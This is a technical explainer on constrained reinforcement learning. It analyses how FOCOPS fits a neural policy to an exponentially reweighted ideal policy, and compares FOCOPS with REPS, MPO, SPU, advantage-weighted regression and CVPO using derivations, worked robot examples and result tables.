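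*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a similar scheme that takes one natural gradient step, with an entropy bonus, for each change in the Lagrange multiplier. It proves that the algorithm returns a policy within order $\epsilon$ of the best after about $1/\epsilon^7$ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this bound by 128, compared with 4 for the average guarantee, which needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates.

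## How does FOCOPS fit a neural network to the ideal policy?

The network usually cannot represent the ideal policy $\pi^*$. *First Order Optimization in Policy Space for Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), the preprint of the FOCOPS paper, uses a Gaussian policy. For each state, the network outputs a mean torque for each motor, and the spread around that mean is the same in every state. $\pi^*$ is the current Gaussian multiplied by an exponential of the advantages, and the product can have almost any shape. If a hard push and a gentle push both work better than a moderate one, $\pi^*$ may have two peaks, which the network cannot reproduce because a Gaussian has only one.

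The second stage of FOCOPS therefore looks for the network policy closest to $\pi^*$. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)[s]\big],$$

averaged over the states that the current policy visited.

### Why the normalising constant drops out

This loss seems to require the probabilities of $\pi^*$, and those contain $Z(s)$, which is impractical to compute. But $\pi^*$ enters the KL divergence only through its logarithm, which turns the product in Theorem 1 into a sum:

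$$\log\pi^*(a|s)=\log\pi_k(a|s)+\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}-\log Z(s).$$

Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for each state,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A-\nu A_C\big]+\log Z.$$

$Z$ depends on the current policy, the advantages and the two multipliers, but not on the weights $\theta$ that we are training. Its gradient is zero, so it has no effect on training.

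The middle term is an average over actions of the new policy, so FOCOPS weights each recorded action by $\pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$, as in the surrogates. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(A-\nu A_C\big)\Big].$$

This is Corollary 1 of Zhang and colleagues. FOCOPS can compute or estimate every term on the right-hand side without evaluating $\pi^*$ or sampling actions from it. The first term compares two Gaussians and has an exact formula, and the second can be estimated from one recorded action per state. The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ would be an average over actions of $\pi^*$.

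Dropping $Z$ makes it impossible to tell from the computed loss how close the network is to its target. For the three-stride robot from the previous section, with $\lambda=1.5$ and $\nu=0$, $\log Z\approx0.309$. The true loss starts at 0.309 and falls to 0 if the policy reaches $\pi^*$. Without $\log Z$, the computed loss for the same training run starts at 0 and ends at −0.309. On a real robot $Z$ is unknown, so an engineer who saw the loss level off at −0.2 could not tell whether the network had nearly matched $\pi^*$ or had stopped far from it.

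### One iteration of the algorithm

Each iteration has five steps. The numbers are Zhang and colleagues' settings for the speed-limit tasks.

1. Run the current policy for 2,048 time steps and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the discounted cost over the recorded runs to estimate $J_C(\pi_k)$, and estimate both kinds of advantage with GAE.
3. Update $\nu$ once.
4. Shuffle the data into minibatches of 64. For each one, take a gradient step on the two value networks and a gradient step on the policy. Make up to ten passes through the data.
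5. After each pass, compute the average KL divergence from $\pi_k$. If it exceeds $\delta=0.02$, end the iteration early.

An iteration that doesn't end early takes 320 gradient steps on the policy, and a run of one million samples has about 488 iterations. For tasks where the robot runs around a circle, Zhang and colleagues collect 50,000 steps at a time, use minibatches of 1,000, and set $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.04$.

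FOCOPS doesn't need a Fisher matrix, conjugate gradients or a line search, which is its main practical advantage over CPO. But Theorem 1 requires the exact values of $\lambda$ and $\nu$ at every iteration, and FOCOPS doesn't compute them.

### A fixed λ

Zhang and colleagues try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the best one fixed throughout training, instead of solving the dual problem for it. They justify this by analogy with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly and a fixed weight on the bonus (the temperature) often works well.

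The coefficient $\lambda$ in FOCOPS is only partly analogous to the temperature in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which determines how random the final policy is. Because $\lambda$ penalises distance from the current policy, which changes at every iteration, it mostly sets how fast the policy changes. If the advantages stayed the same, ten exact updates with $\lambda=15$ would produce the same policy as one with $\lambda=1.5$.

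One detail makes a fixed value more reasonable than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Assuming they do so separately for reward and cost, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_C$, the exponent in Theorem 1 becomes

$$\frac1\lambda\Big(\frac{A}{\sigma_A}-\nu\frac{A_C}{\sigma_C}\Big)=\frac{1}{\lambda\sigma_A}\Big(A-\nu\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_C}A_C\Big).$$

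In the original units, the temperature is therefore $\lambda\sigma_A$, which adapts to each batch, and the weight on cost is $\nu\sigma_A/\sigma_C$. This helps explain how one setting can work for robots whose rewards differ greatly in scale. It also means the updates don't shrink by themselves late in training, when most of the variation in the advantages may be noise. Zhang and colleagues steadily reduce the policy's learning rate to zero over the run, which makes the late updates small.

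### What the update of ν leaves out

FOCOPS adjusts $\nu$ by gradient descent on the dual. The second term of the exact derivative, $\tilde b-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi^*}[A_C]$, is an average over actions of $\pi^*$, which FOCOPS cannot sample. Zhang and colleagues argue that $\pi^*$ is close to $\pi_k$, under which advantages average to zero, and they set the term to zero. (The misprint of $A$ for $A_C$ in their Corollary 2 therefore does not affect the algorithm, because both advantages average to zero under $\pi_k$.) The remaining rule is

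$$\nu\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\nu-\alpha\,(b-J_C(\pi_k)),\;0,\;\nu_{\max}\big),$$

where the step size $\alpha$ absorbs the factor $1-\gamma$, and the clipping keeps $\nu$ between 0 and a ceiling $\nu_{\max}$. This is the price update of the Lagrangian methods, with a ceiling added.

The closeness argument is weak because it would also imply that the expected reward advantage under $\pi^*$ is about zero, which would make the update pointless. The discarded term can be ignored only if it is small compared with the remaining term, which is close to zero near the cost limit. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the robot's cost return is 10 over the limit, so $\tilde b=-0.1$. An update that gives an average cost advantage of 0.1 adds another 10 to the surrogate cost, so the discarded term is as large as the one FOCOPS keeps.

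The problem is clearest for the three-stride robot, which starts exactly at its limit with $\nu=0$. With $\lambda=1.5$, the exact derivative is −0.544, so gradient descent would raise $\nu$. The shortcut gives a derivative of 0, so $\nu$ does not move, and FOCOPS trains the network towards a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.544. FOCOPS can raise $\nu$ only at the next iteration, after the robot has incurred the extra cost.

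The shortcut can also move $\nu$ in the wrong direction. Suppose the same robot is 0.05 over the limit and $\nu=2$. The target policy would lower its cost by about 0.129, more than the 0.05 needed. The exact derivative is about +0.079, so $\nu$ should fall, but the shortcut gives −0.05, so $\nu$ rises and the next policy is more cautious than it needs to be.

Both errors come from a delay. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\nu$ rises by 0.1 per iteration while a robot stays 10 over its limit. Reaching a ceiling of 2 from 0 takes 20 iterations, or about 41,000 time steps of excessive speed. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe this delay as a general weakness of methods that adjust a multiplier gradually. The agent is unsafe while the multiplier is still small and too conservative once it has grown large, so its cost swings above and below the limit.

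Their remedy uses information that FOCOPS already has. During the minibatch steps, the recorded cost advantages, weighted by $\pi_\theta/\pi_k$, give an estimate of the cost of the policy in training. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds a penalty as soon as that estimate exceeds the limit. In effect, the price of cost becomes

$$\nu+\kappa\,\frac{\max(0,\;\hat J_C(\theta)-b)}{\|\nabla_\theta \hat J_C(\theta_k)\|^2},$$

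where $\hat J_C(\theta)$ is the surrogate cost and $\kappa$ is a setting between 0 and 1. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The price is higher where the cost responds weakly to the weights, since a weak response calls for a stronger push. If the three-stride robot has a table of softmax weights and $\kappa=0.85$, the value that Belouadah and colleagues use for walking robots, a policy 0.15 over the limit faces a price of about 0.7 even though $\nu$ is still 0. That is less than the 1.6 it needs, but the correction begins within the same update.

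The shortcut has one advantage over the exact dual when no policy in the trust region satisfies the cost limit. In that case, the exact dual's multipliers grow without bound, whereas FOCOPS raises $\nu$ once per iteration by a fixed multiple of the violation and caps it at $\nu_{\max}$, so training can continue while the robot recovers.

### Rejected states and early stopping

With $\lambda$ fixed, nothing guarantees that the target policy is inside the trust region. FOCOPS uses $\delta$ in two other ways to keep the network's policy near $\pi_k$. The average KL divergence decides when to end the iteration, as in step 5. FOCOPS also checks each state in a minibatch separately. If $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)[s]$ exceeds $\delta$, that state contributes nothing to the gradient:

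$$\hat\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\Big[\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)[s_j]-\frac1\lambda\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a_j|s_j)}{\pi_k(a_j|s_j)}\big(\hat A_j-\nu\hat A_{C,j}\big)\Big]\,\mathbf 1\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)[s_j]\le\delta\big\}.$$

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues present this mask as protection against sampling error. In the published version, they justify it by saying that a first-order method's approximations are accurate only near the starting policy.

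The mask is stricter than the trust region in Theorem 1, which limits only the KL divergence averaged over states. An ideal update changes the policy most in the states where the choice of action matters most. Suppose the net advantages vary twice as much in half of the states as in the other half. For small updates, the KL divergence is then about four times as large in those states. If the average is 0.02, the divergence is about 0.032 in those states and 0.008 in the others. The mask stops learning in the first group once the divergence there reaches 0.02, well before the policy reaches its target.

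A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper questioned the mask, suggesting that a state whose policy has moved far from $\pi_k$ may also be far from $\pi^*$, in which case training should give that state more attention. Whether this is right depends on how the policy moved. If it moved towards a distant target, it is far from $\pi_k$ but closer to $\pi^*$ than before. If noise or the training of other states pushed it the wrong way, the objection is sound, because the mask removes the whole gradient for that state, including the KL term that would pull the policy back. PPO's clipping, by contrast, keeps the gradient for an action whose probability has moved in the wrong direction.

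Early stopping doesn't strictly limit the size of the update either. In the preprint's outline of the algorithm, FOCOPS checks the average divergence after a complete pass, which is 32 gradient steps in the speed-limit tasks. If the divergence is too large, FOCOPS stops but keeps the new weights, whereas CPO shortens a step that fails its checks.

The source code of OmniSafe (2023), a library used to run these experiments, departs further from the formula. It has separate thresholds for the mask and the early stop, adds an optional entropy bonus, and measures the divergence for the early stop in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_\theta)$. It also divides the net advantage $A-\nu A_C$ by $1+\nu$, so that a large $\nu$ changes the balance between reward and cost without making the gradient much larger. This is equivalent to replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda(1+\nu)$, so at $\nu=2$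 the temperature is three times its nominal value. Experiments that use OmniSafe therefore test a somewhat different algorithm from the one in the paper.

### The same objective without the ideal policy

Multiplying the loss by $-\lambda$ shows what FOCOPS maximises:

$$-\lambda\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(A-\nu A_C\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)[s]\big]+\text{constant}.$$

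This is the surrogate reward, minus $\nu$ times the surrogate cost, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Adding a KL penalty to a Lagrangian method gives the same objective without using Theorem 1. The theorem justifies the objective by showing that its maximiser is the best constrained update when the network is unlimited and the multipliers are right. But FOCOPS doesn't compute the right multipliers, so much of that justification is lost in practice.

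At the start of an iteration, even the KL penalty has no effect. Its gradient in one state is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}+1\Big].$$

When $\pi_\theta=\pi_k$, the logarithm is zero. The remaining term is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1, so the whole expression is zero. The first minibatch step is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step on reward minus $\nu$ times cost, scaled by $1/\lambda$. If FOCOPS took only one gradient step per iteration, it would make no use of $\pi^*$.

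PPO-Lagrangian starts from the same gradient, apart from the factor $1/\lambda$, because its clipping has no effect while all the ratios equal 1. It also uses only gradient steps, and Zhang and colleagues give its multiplier the same starting value and learning rate as in FOCOPS. In the remaining steps, FOCOPS keeps the policy close to the old one with a penalty that grows with distance, a mask for each state and an early stop, whereas PPO-Lagrangian clips each action's probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. FOCOPS also updates $\nu$ before training the policy rather than afterwards, so it responds to a violation one iteration sooner.

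PPO-Lagrangian may also differ in how it treats the cost. Zhang and colleagues write its objective with clipping on the reward term alone, which would leave nothing to limit a large policy change driven by the cost term. They don't give the gradient of that term. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper raised this point, and added that without the KL terms the gradients of FOCOPS and the Lagrangian baselines might look very similar. The objective above supports the reviewer.

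The effect of the remaining differences depends on the task. Belouadah and colleagues ran FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe with a cost limit of 25. On HalfCheetah, a running task, both stayed within the limit on average, and FOCOPS earned a reward of 2,871, compared with 1,841 for PPO-Lagrangian. On PointGoal, a navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, while FOCOPS earned 15.6 at a cost of 30.8.

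### Does the choice of λ matter?

Zhang and colleagues trained FOCOPS with ten values of $\lambda$ on their six speed-limit tasks, keeping everything else fixed. They divided each result by an unconstrained PPO agent's result, so a reward of 0.73 means 73% of what that agent earned. The table gives eight of the ten values.

| $\lambda$ | Reward, all tasks | Reward, Humanoid | Reward, Walker2d | Reward, Hopper | Cost, all tasks |
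|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

FOCOPS is largely insensitive to $\lambda$ between 1 and 3, where the average reward stays between 0.70 and 0.73. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for $\lambda$ in general, which is too broad. The average falls to 0.53 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.63 at $\lambda=5$, and on Walker2d the worst setting earns half as much reward as the best. The main text of the preprint says that the worst choice of $\lambda$ lowers performance by only 2.3% on average, which does not fit these figures. Cost hardly changes with $\lambda$, as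 we would expect, because $\nu$, not $\lambda$, responds to the cost limit.

A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper suggested that $\delta$ may explain why results vary little across the middle of the $\lambda$ range. Because $\delta$ controls both the mask and the early stop, it may act like an adaptive $\lambda$ and hide the effect of the fixed $\lambda$. The reviewer asked for tests that also vary $\delta$, but the published sensitivity tests vary only $\lambda$ and $\nu_{\max}$.

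The three-stride robot example suggests that the reviewer is at least partly right. With $\nu=0$ and $\lambda=1.5$, the target's KL divergence from the current policy is 0.266, about 13 times the limit of 0.02. Training stops partway to the target, when the KL penalty cancels about a quarter of the push from the advantages. At this $\nu$, any $\lambda$ below about 6 puts the target outside the trust region, so $\delta$ determines where the policy ends up. At $\nu\approx1.6$, the right value for this robot, the target's divergence is only 0.0125, and $\lambda$ determines that instead.

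In this example, $\delta$ stops the update early when $\nu$ is too low, which is also when the shortcut for $\nu$ does the most harm. Stopping at a divergence of 0.02 leaves the robot about 0.15 over its cost limit instead of 0.544. Early stopping can't correct $\nu$, but it limits the damage from each update until $\nu$ has risen enough.

The drops at both ends of the table are consistent with this account. At $\lambda=5$, the penalty probably limits the policy before $\delta$ does, and the robot learns too slowly to finish within a million samples. At $\lambda=0.1$, the advantages have 15 times as much weight relative to the KL penalty as they do at $\lambda=1.5$, so the policy may reach the stopping point after a few noisy minibatches and leave most of the data unused. Confirming either explanation would require an experiment that varies $\lambda$ and $\delta$ together.

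### The ceiling on ν

The ceiling $\nu_{\max}$ has almost no effect on reward. Zhang and colleagues tried ceilings of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, as well as no ceiling, and the average normalised reward stayed between 0.71 and 0.74. But if the ceiling is too low, the policy can exceed the cost limit, which is about 0.5 on these tasks. With $\nu_{\max}=1$, the normalised cost was 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer, compared with 0.47 and 0.51 at $\nu_{\max}=2$. A ceiling of 1 apparently kept $\nu$ too low to enforce the limit.

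The Lagrangian baselines are more sensitive than FOCOPS to the ceiling $\nu_{\max}$. Compared with $\nu_{\max}=1$, removing the ceiling lowered PPO-Lagrangian's average reward from 0.66 to 0.55 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.61 to 0.48. Some of TRPO-Lagrangian's reward at $\nu_{\max}=1$ came from going well over the cost limit on HalfCheetah, at a normalised cost of 0.68. This doesn't explain PPO-Lagrangian's drop, since its average cost was close to the limit at every setting. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts $\nu$ in nearly the same way as FOCOPS, so its greater sensitivity probably comes from how it limits each policy update.

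## How are these methods related to advantage-weighted regression?

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and FOCOPS both fit a network to the same kind of ideal policy, the current policy reweighted by an exponential of the advantage, but they do so in different ways. AWR uses supervised learning to raise the log-probability of each recorded action, with larger increases for better actions. FOCOPS follows a policy gradient. Both methods grew out of work that began ten years before FOCOPS. The original papers write the temperature as $\eta$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$, and we use $\lambda$ throughout.

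### From Relative Entropy Policy Search to MPO

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, introduced an algorithm (REPS) that maximises average reward while staying close to the observed data. Its KL limit covers states and actions jointly, so it restricts where the robot goes as well as what it does there. The solution is

$$\pi(a|s)\propto q(s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad \delta(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

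where $q$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data and $s'$ is the next state. Apart from the missing discount factor, $\delta$ is the expected value of the one-step prediction error in GAE. The function $V$ comes from the optimisation itself. Its parameters are Lagrange multipliers on the requirement that the new state distribution be one the new policy would produce, and REPS finds them together with $\lambda$ by minimising a dual.

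REPS optimises over the state distribution too, so in principle it avoids the surrogate's error from using the old policy's states. But its dual is harder to solve, with one unknown for every state feature instead of one or two in total. Peters and colleagues tested REPS on small problems and on simulated table tennis, where it learned to choose among strokes. Starting from a policy that succeeded 24% of the time, it could settle too early at a success rate of about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%.

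Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) brought the idea to deep networks in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*. Their algorithm, MPO, treats control as statistical inference. It assumes the robot will succeed and infers which actions it is likely to have taken, using expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step fixes the distribution of states and maximises the expected value of $Q$ under a KL limit, which gives $\pi^*\propto\pi_k\exp(Q/\lambda)$. The M-step fits the network to $\pi^*$ by weighted maximum likelihood. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this fit as a projection back to the policies the network can represent, as in FOCOPS.

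Using $Q$ instead of the advantage doesn't change $\pi^*$. The two differ by $V(s)$, which scales every action's weight in a state by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(s)$ cancels that factor.

MPO learns $Q$ from stored experience and can then evaluate several actions in one state without running the robot again. On 18 simulated control tasks, it needed fewer than 1,000 runs on average, or about a million time steps, to reach its best performance. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it found a good policy in about 70,000 runs, compared with about a million for PPO.

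Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tried a network in place of the nonparametric $\pi^*$, which makes the M-step unnecessary. Final performance fell only slightly, but learning slowed because the network needed a stricter KL limit.

### What FOCOPS took from Supervised Policy Update

FOCOPS builds directly on SPU, which the same three researchers presented in *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018). SPU drops the inference argument and uses the two stages simply to solve a constrained optimisation problem. Its objective is the surrogate reward, with no cost term.

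Most of FOCOPS already appears in earlier work: the closed form for $\pi^*$, the loss $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ and its gradient, a tuned, fixed $\lambda$, a per-state mask, and early stopping on the average KL divergence. FOCOPS adds the cost advantage to the exponent and introduces the rule for updating $\nu$.

FOCOPS inherits its mask from SPU, whose optimisation problem limits the average KL divergence to $\delta$ and the divergence in each state to $\epsilon$. In the exact solution, most states share one $\lambda$, and any state that would exceed $\epsilon$ gets a larger one. Vuong and colleagues simplify this by using one $\lambda$ everywhere and dropping a state from the gradient once its divergence passes $\epsilon$. The mask therefore stands in for SPU's per-state constraint. It looked out of place in FOCOPS because FOCOPS omits that constraint. FOCOPS also uses the same $\delta$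 for both thresholds.

The mask also improves performance substantially. On ten simulated robot tasks, SPU outperformed TRPO by 27%. This lead fell to 9% without the mask, 4% without the KL term in the gradient, and 24% without early stopping, even though Vuong and colleagues retuned the remaining settings each time. PPO also outperformed TRPO by 9% in the same tests, so SPU without its mask was no better than PPO. The tasks had no cost limit, but the results weaken the NeurIPS reviewer's objection that masked states may be the ones that need the most attention.

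On 60 Atari games, SPU's final scores averaged 55% above PPO's, but SPU was clearly better in only 15 games. PPO was clearly better in 9, and the two performed about equally in the other 36.

SPU also shows that the exponential form depends on how we measure the distance between policies. If the trust region limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)$, the update instead multiplies the current probabilities by $c(s)/(c'(s)-A(s,a))$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants for each state. If it limits each probability ratio, as PPO's clipping does, the factor is $1+cA$, restricted to a range between a minimum and a maximum. This version beat TRPO by only 6%.

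### Deriving advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from CPO's one-step problem without the cost constraint, so their ideal policy is Theorem 1's with $\nu=0$. They then minimise the KL divergence in the opposite order from FOCOPS:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi^*(a|s)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)].$$

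The first term doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$. The second is an average over actions of $\pi^*$, which we can't sample, but we do have actions from $\pi_k$, and we know that $\pi^*/\pi_k=\exp(A/\lambda)/Z$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)]=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\Big].$$

AWR maximises this expression, averaged over states, but leaves out $1/Z(s)$. Each training step is then supervised learning on recorded actions, with each example weighted by $\exp(A/\lambda)$.

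Peng and colleagues equate the version without $1/Z(s)$ with the KL problem, but the two are equivalent only if $Z$ is the same in every state or the network can match $\pi^*$ everywhere. AWR minimises the average of $Z(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)[s]$, so it gives more weight to states with a larger $Z$. For the three-stride robot with $\lambda=1.5$ and $\nu=0$, $Z$ is about 1.36. In a state where the advantages are twice as large, it is about 2.84, so a network that can't fit both states well will favour the second. This may be harmless, or even useful, because the choice of action matters more there. FOCOPS doesn't weight states by $Z$, because $Z$ drops out of its gradient.

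Dropping $Z$ also makes the baseline $V(s)$ essential. AWR's predecessor, reward-weighted regression (RWR), weights each action by the exponential of its whole return. With exact normalisation that would give the same policy. Without it, a state worth 5 more than another gets about 28 times the weight at $\lambda=1.5$, whatever the robot does there. When Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from AWR, performance dropped noticeably. The gap between RWR and AWR in their main results is large, though it also reflects AWR's use of stored data:

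| Task | PPO | SAC | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is a more complex algorithm that also learns from stored data. AWR performs almost as well as SAC on two of these tasks and better on Hopper, but much worse on Humanoid.

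### Exponential weights and clipping

At the start of an iteration, AWR and FOCOPS update the policy in nearly the same direction if advantages are small compared with $\lambda$. At that point $\pi_\theta=\pi_k$, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own actions is zero, and we can subtract 1 from AWR's weights without changing the expected gradient. The resulting weight, $\exp(A/\lambda)-1$, is close to FOCOPS's $A/\lambda$ for small advantages.

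The two weights diverge as the advantage grows in magnitude. At $A/\lambda=3$, AWR's effective weight is about 19 and FOCOPS's is 3. At $A/\lambda=-3$, they are about −0.95 and −3. AWR therefore changes the policy much more in response to an action that turned out unusually well than to one that turned out badly. A few examples can dominate a batch, even if their high advantages came from luck or an error in the value network.

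Peng and colleagues found that such weights sometimes made the gradients explode, so they cap each weight at a maximum. The cap changes the target policy by giving the best actions less probability than they would otherwise receive. With a cost constraint, this could push the policy over its limit even when $\nu$ is correct. The three-stride robot at its cost limit has weights of 0.937, 1.237 and 0.862. An artificially low cap of 1.1 reduces only the medium stride's weight. Because that stride's cost is below average, the robot ends up about 0.009 over its limit. A real cap would be higher, but advantages in real tasks also vary far more.

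FOCOPS doesn't need such a cap because its gradient contains probability ratios instead of exponentials, and the mask and early stopping help keep those ratios near 1.

### Replayed data and current data

FOCOPS discards its data after each iteration because its gradient depends on the current policy's advantages and action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues leave reusing older data to future work.

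AWR doesn't need those probabilities. It stores the 50,000 most recent time steps and collects about 2,000 more in each iteration, so it trains on data from roughly the last 25 policies. The ideal policy reweights the mixture of these policies, $\mu$, instead of the current policy, and the trust region is also centered on $\mu$. Storing more data makes training steadier but slower, because $\mu$ changes less between iterations. In Peng and colleagues' tests, training only on current data caused instability, possibly because the network overfitted the small batches.

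Weighted regression can be done without replay. For example, *V-MPO* (2019) fits its policy by weighted maximum likelihood using current data, with a KL limit on the fit.

AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset alone. Peng and colleagues gave it a million time steps recorded from trained agents on several tasks, and it matched or exceeded those agents' performance. In this setting, AWR is a form of imitation that copies good actions more than bad ones.

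Old data is harder to use when there is a cost limit. If a policy has only recently become safe, many of the stored runs may still be unsafe. An algorithm that estimates cost from all the stored runs will then overestimate the current policy's cost and set $\nu$ too high. If the policy has recently become less safe, the algorithm will underestimate its cost and set $\nu$ too low, which is more dangerous.

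### Why the order of the KL divergence matters near an obstacle

Suppose a robot must steer around an obstacle at position 0. Passing on the left (near −1) and on the right (near +1) are equally good, and any action within 0.5 of the obstacle has a cost of 1. The ideal policy is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. It takes a costly action about 0.6% of the time.

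The network can produce only one Gaussian. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, as weighted regression does, gives that Gaussian the same mean and variance as $\pi^*$. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.02, so the robot's most likely action is to steer straight at the obstacle, and 38% of its actions are within 0.5 of 0. The ideal policy would easily satisfy a 5% limit on average cost, but the fitted policy's average cost would be more than seven times the limit.

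| Fitted Gaussian | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ (AWR) | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ (FOCOPS) | Costly actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.02 | 0.94 | 3.71 | 38% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

The two orders penalise opposite mistakes. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ is large when the network rarely takes actions that the ideal policy takes often, so the network must cover both sides. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ is large when the network takes actions that the ideal policy avoids, so the best fit covers only one side. Under a safety constraint, taking actions that the ideal policy avoids is usually the worse mistake.

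However, FOCOPS's loss doesn't guarantee that the policy will settle on one side of the obstacle. If gradient descent starts from a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy moves to the right-hand peak. If it starts from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean stays at 0 while the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.85. This is a local minimum where about 45% of the policy's actions are near the obstacle, which is worse than the result of weighted regression. Noise in the gradients might move the policy out of this minimum, but nothing in the method ensures it.

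AWR's order may also be better for exploration. The Gaussian that fits only one side has a fifth of the spread of the other, and a policy that narrows this quickly may stop exploring before it has found the best behaviour. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they fit MPO's network with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ because it makes the policy's randomness less likely to collapse.

The example exaggerates the difference for a single FOCOPS update. With $\delta=0.02$, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 can move its mean by at most 0.2 before training stops. When the ideal policy is that close to $\pi_k$, it can't have two well-separated peaks unless $\pi_k$ already has them, and the two orders give similar results. The order matters more when $\lambda$ is small, when the stored data comes from many different policies, or when the whole dataset is fixed.

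### Weighted regression with a cost limit

Repeating the derivation of AWR with Theorem 1's full formula changes only the weight, which becomes

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVPO, an algorithm based on weights of this kind. CVPO extends MPO with a cost constraint in the E-step. Its ideal policy is $\pi_k\exp((Q-\nu Q_C)/\lambda)/Z$, where $Q_C$ is the expected future cost of an action. This has the same form as FOCOPS's $\pi^*$ because the state values cancel.

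CVPO differs from FOCOPS in how it computes the multipliers. For continuous actions, it samples several actions in each state and scores them with the learned $Q$ and $Q_C$. This gives an estimate of $Z(s)$, so CVPO can solve the dual for both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ at every iteration, whereas FOCOPS raises $\nu$ step by step in response to violations. A supervised M-step with its own trust region then fits the network.

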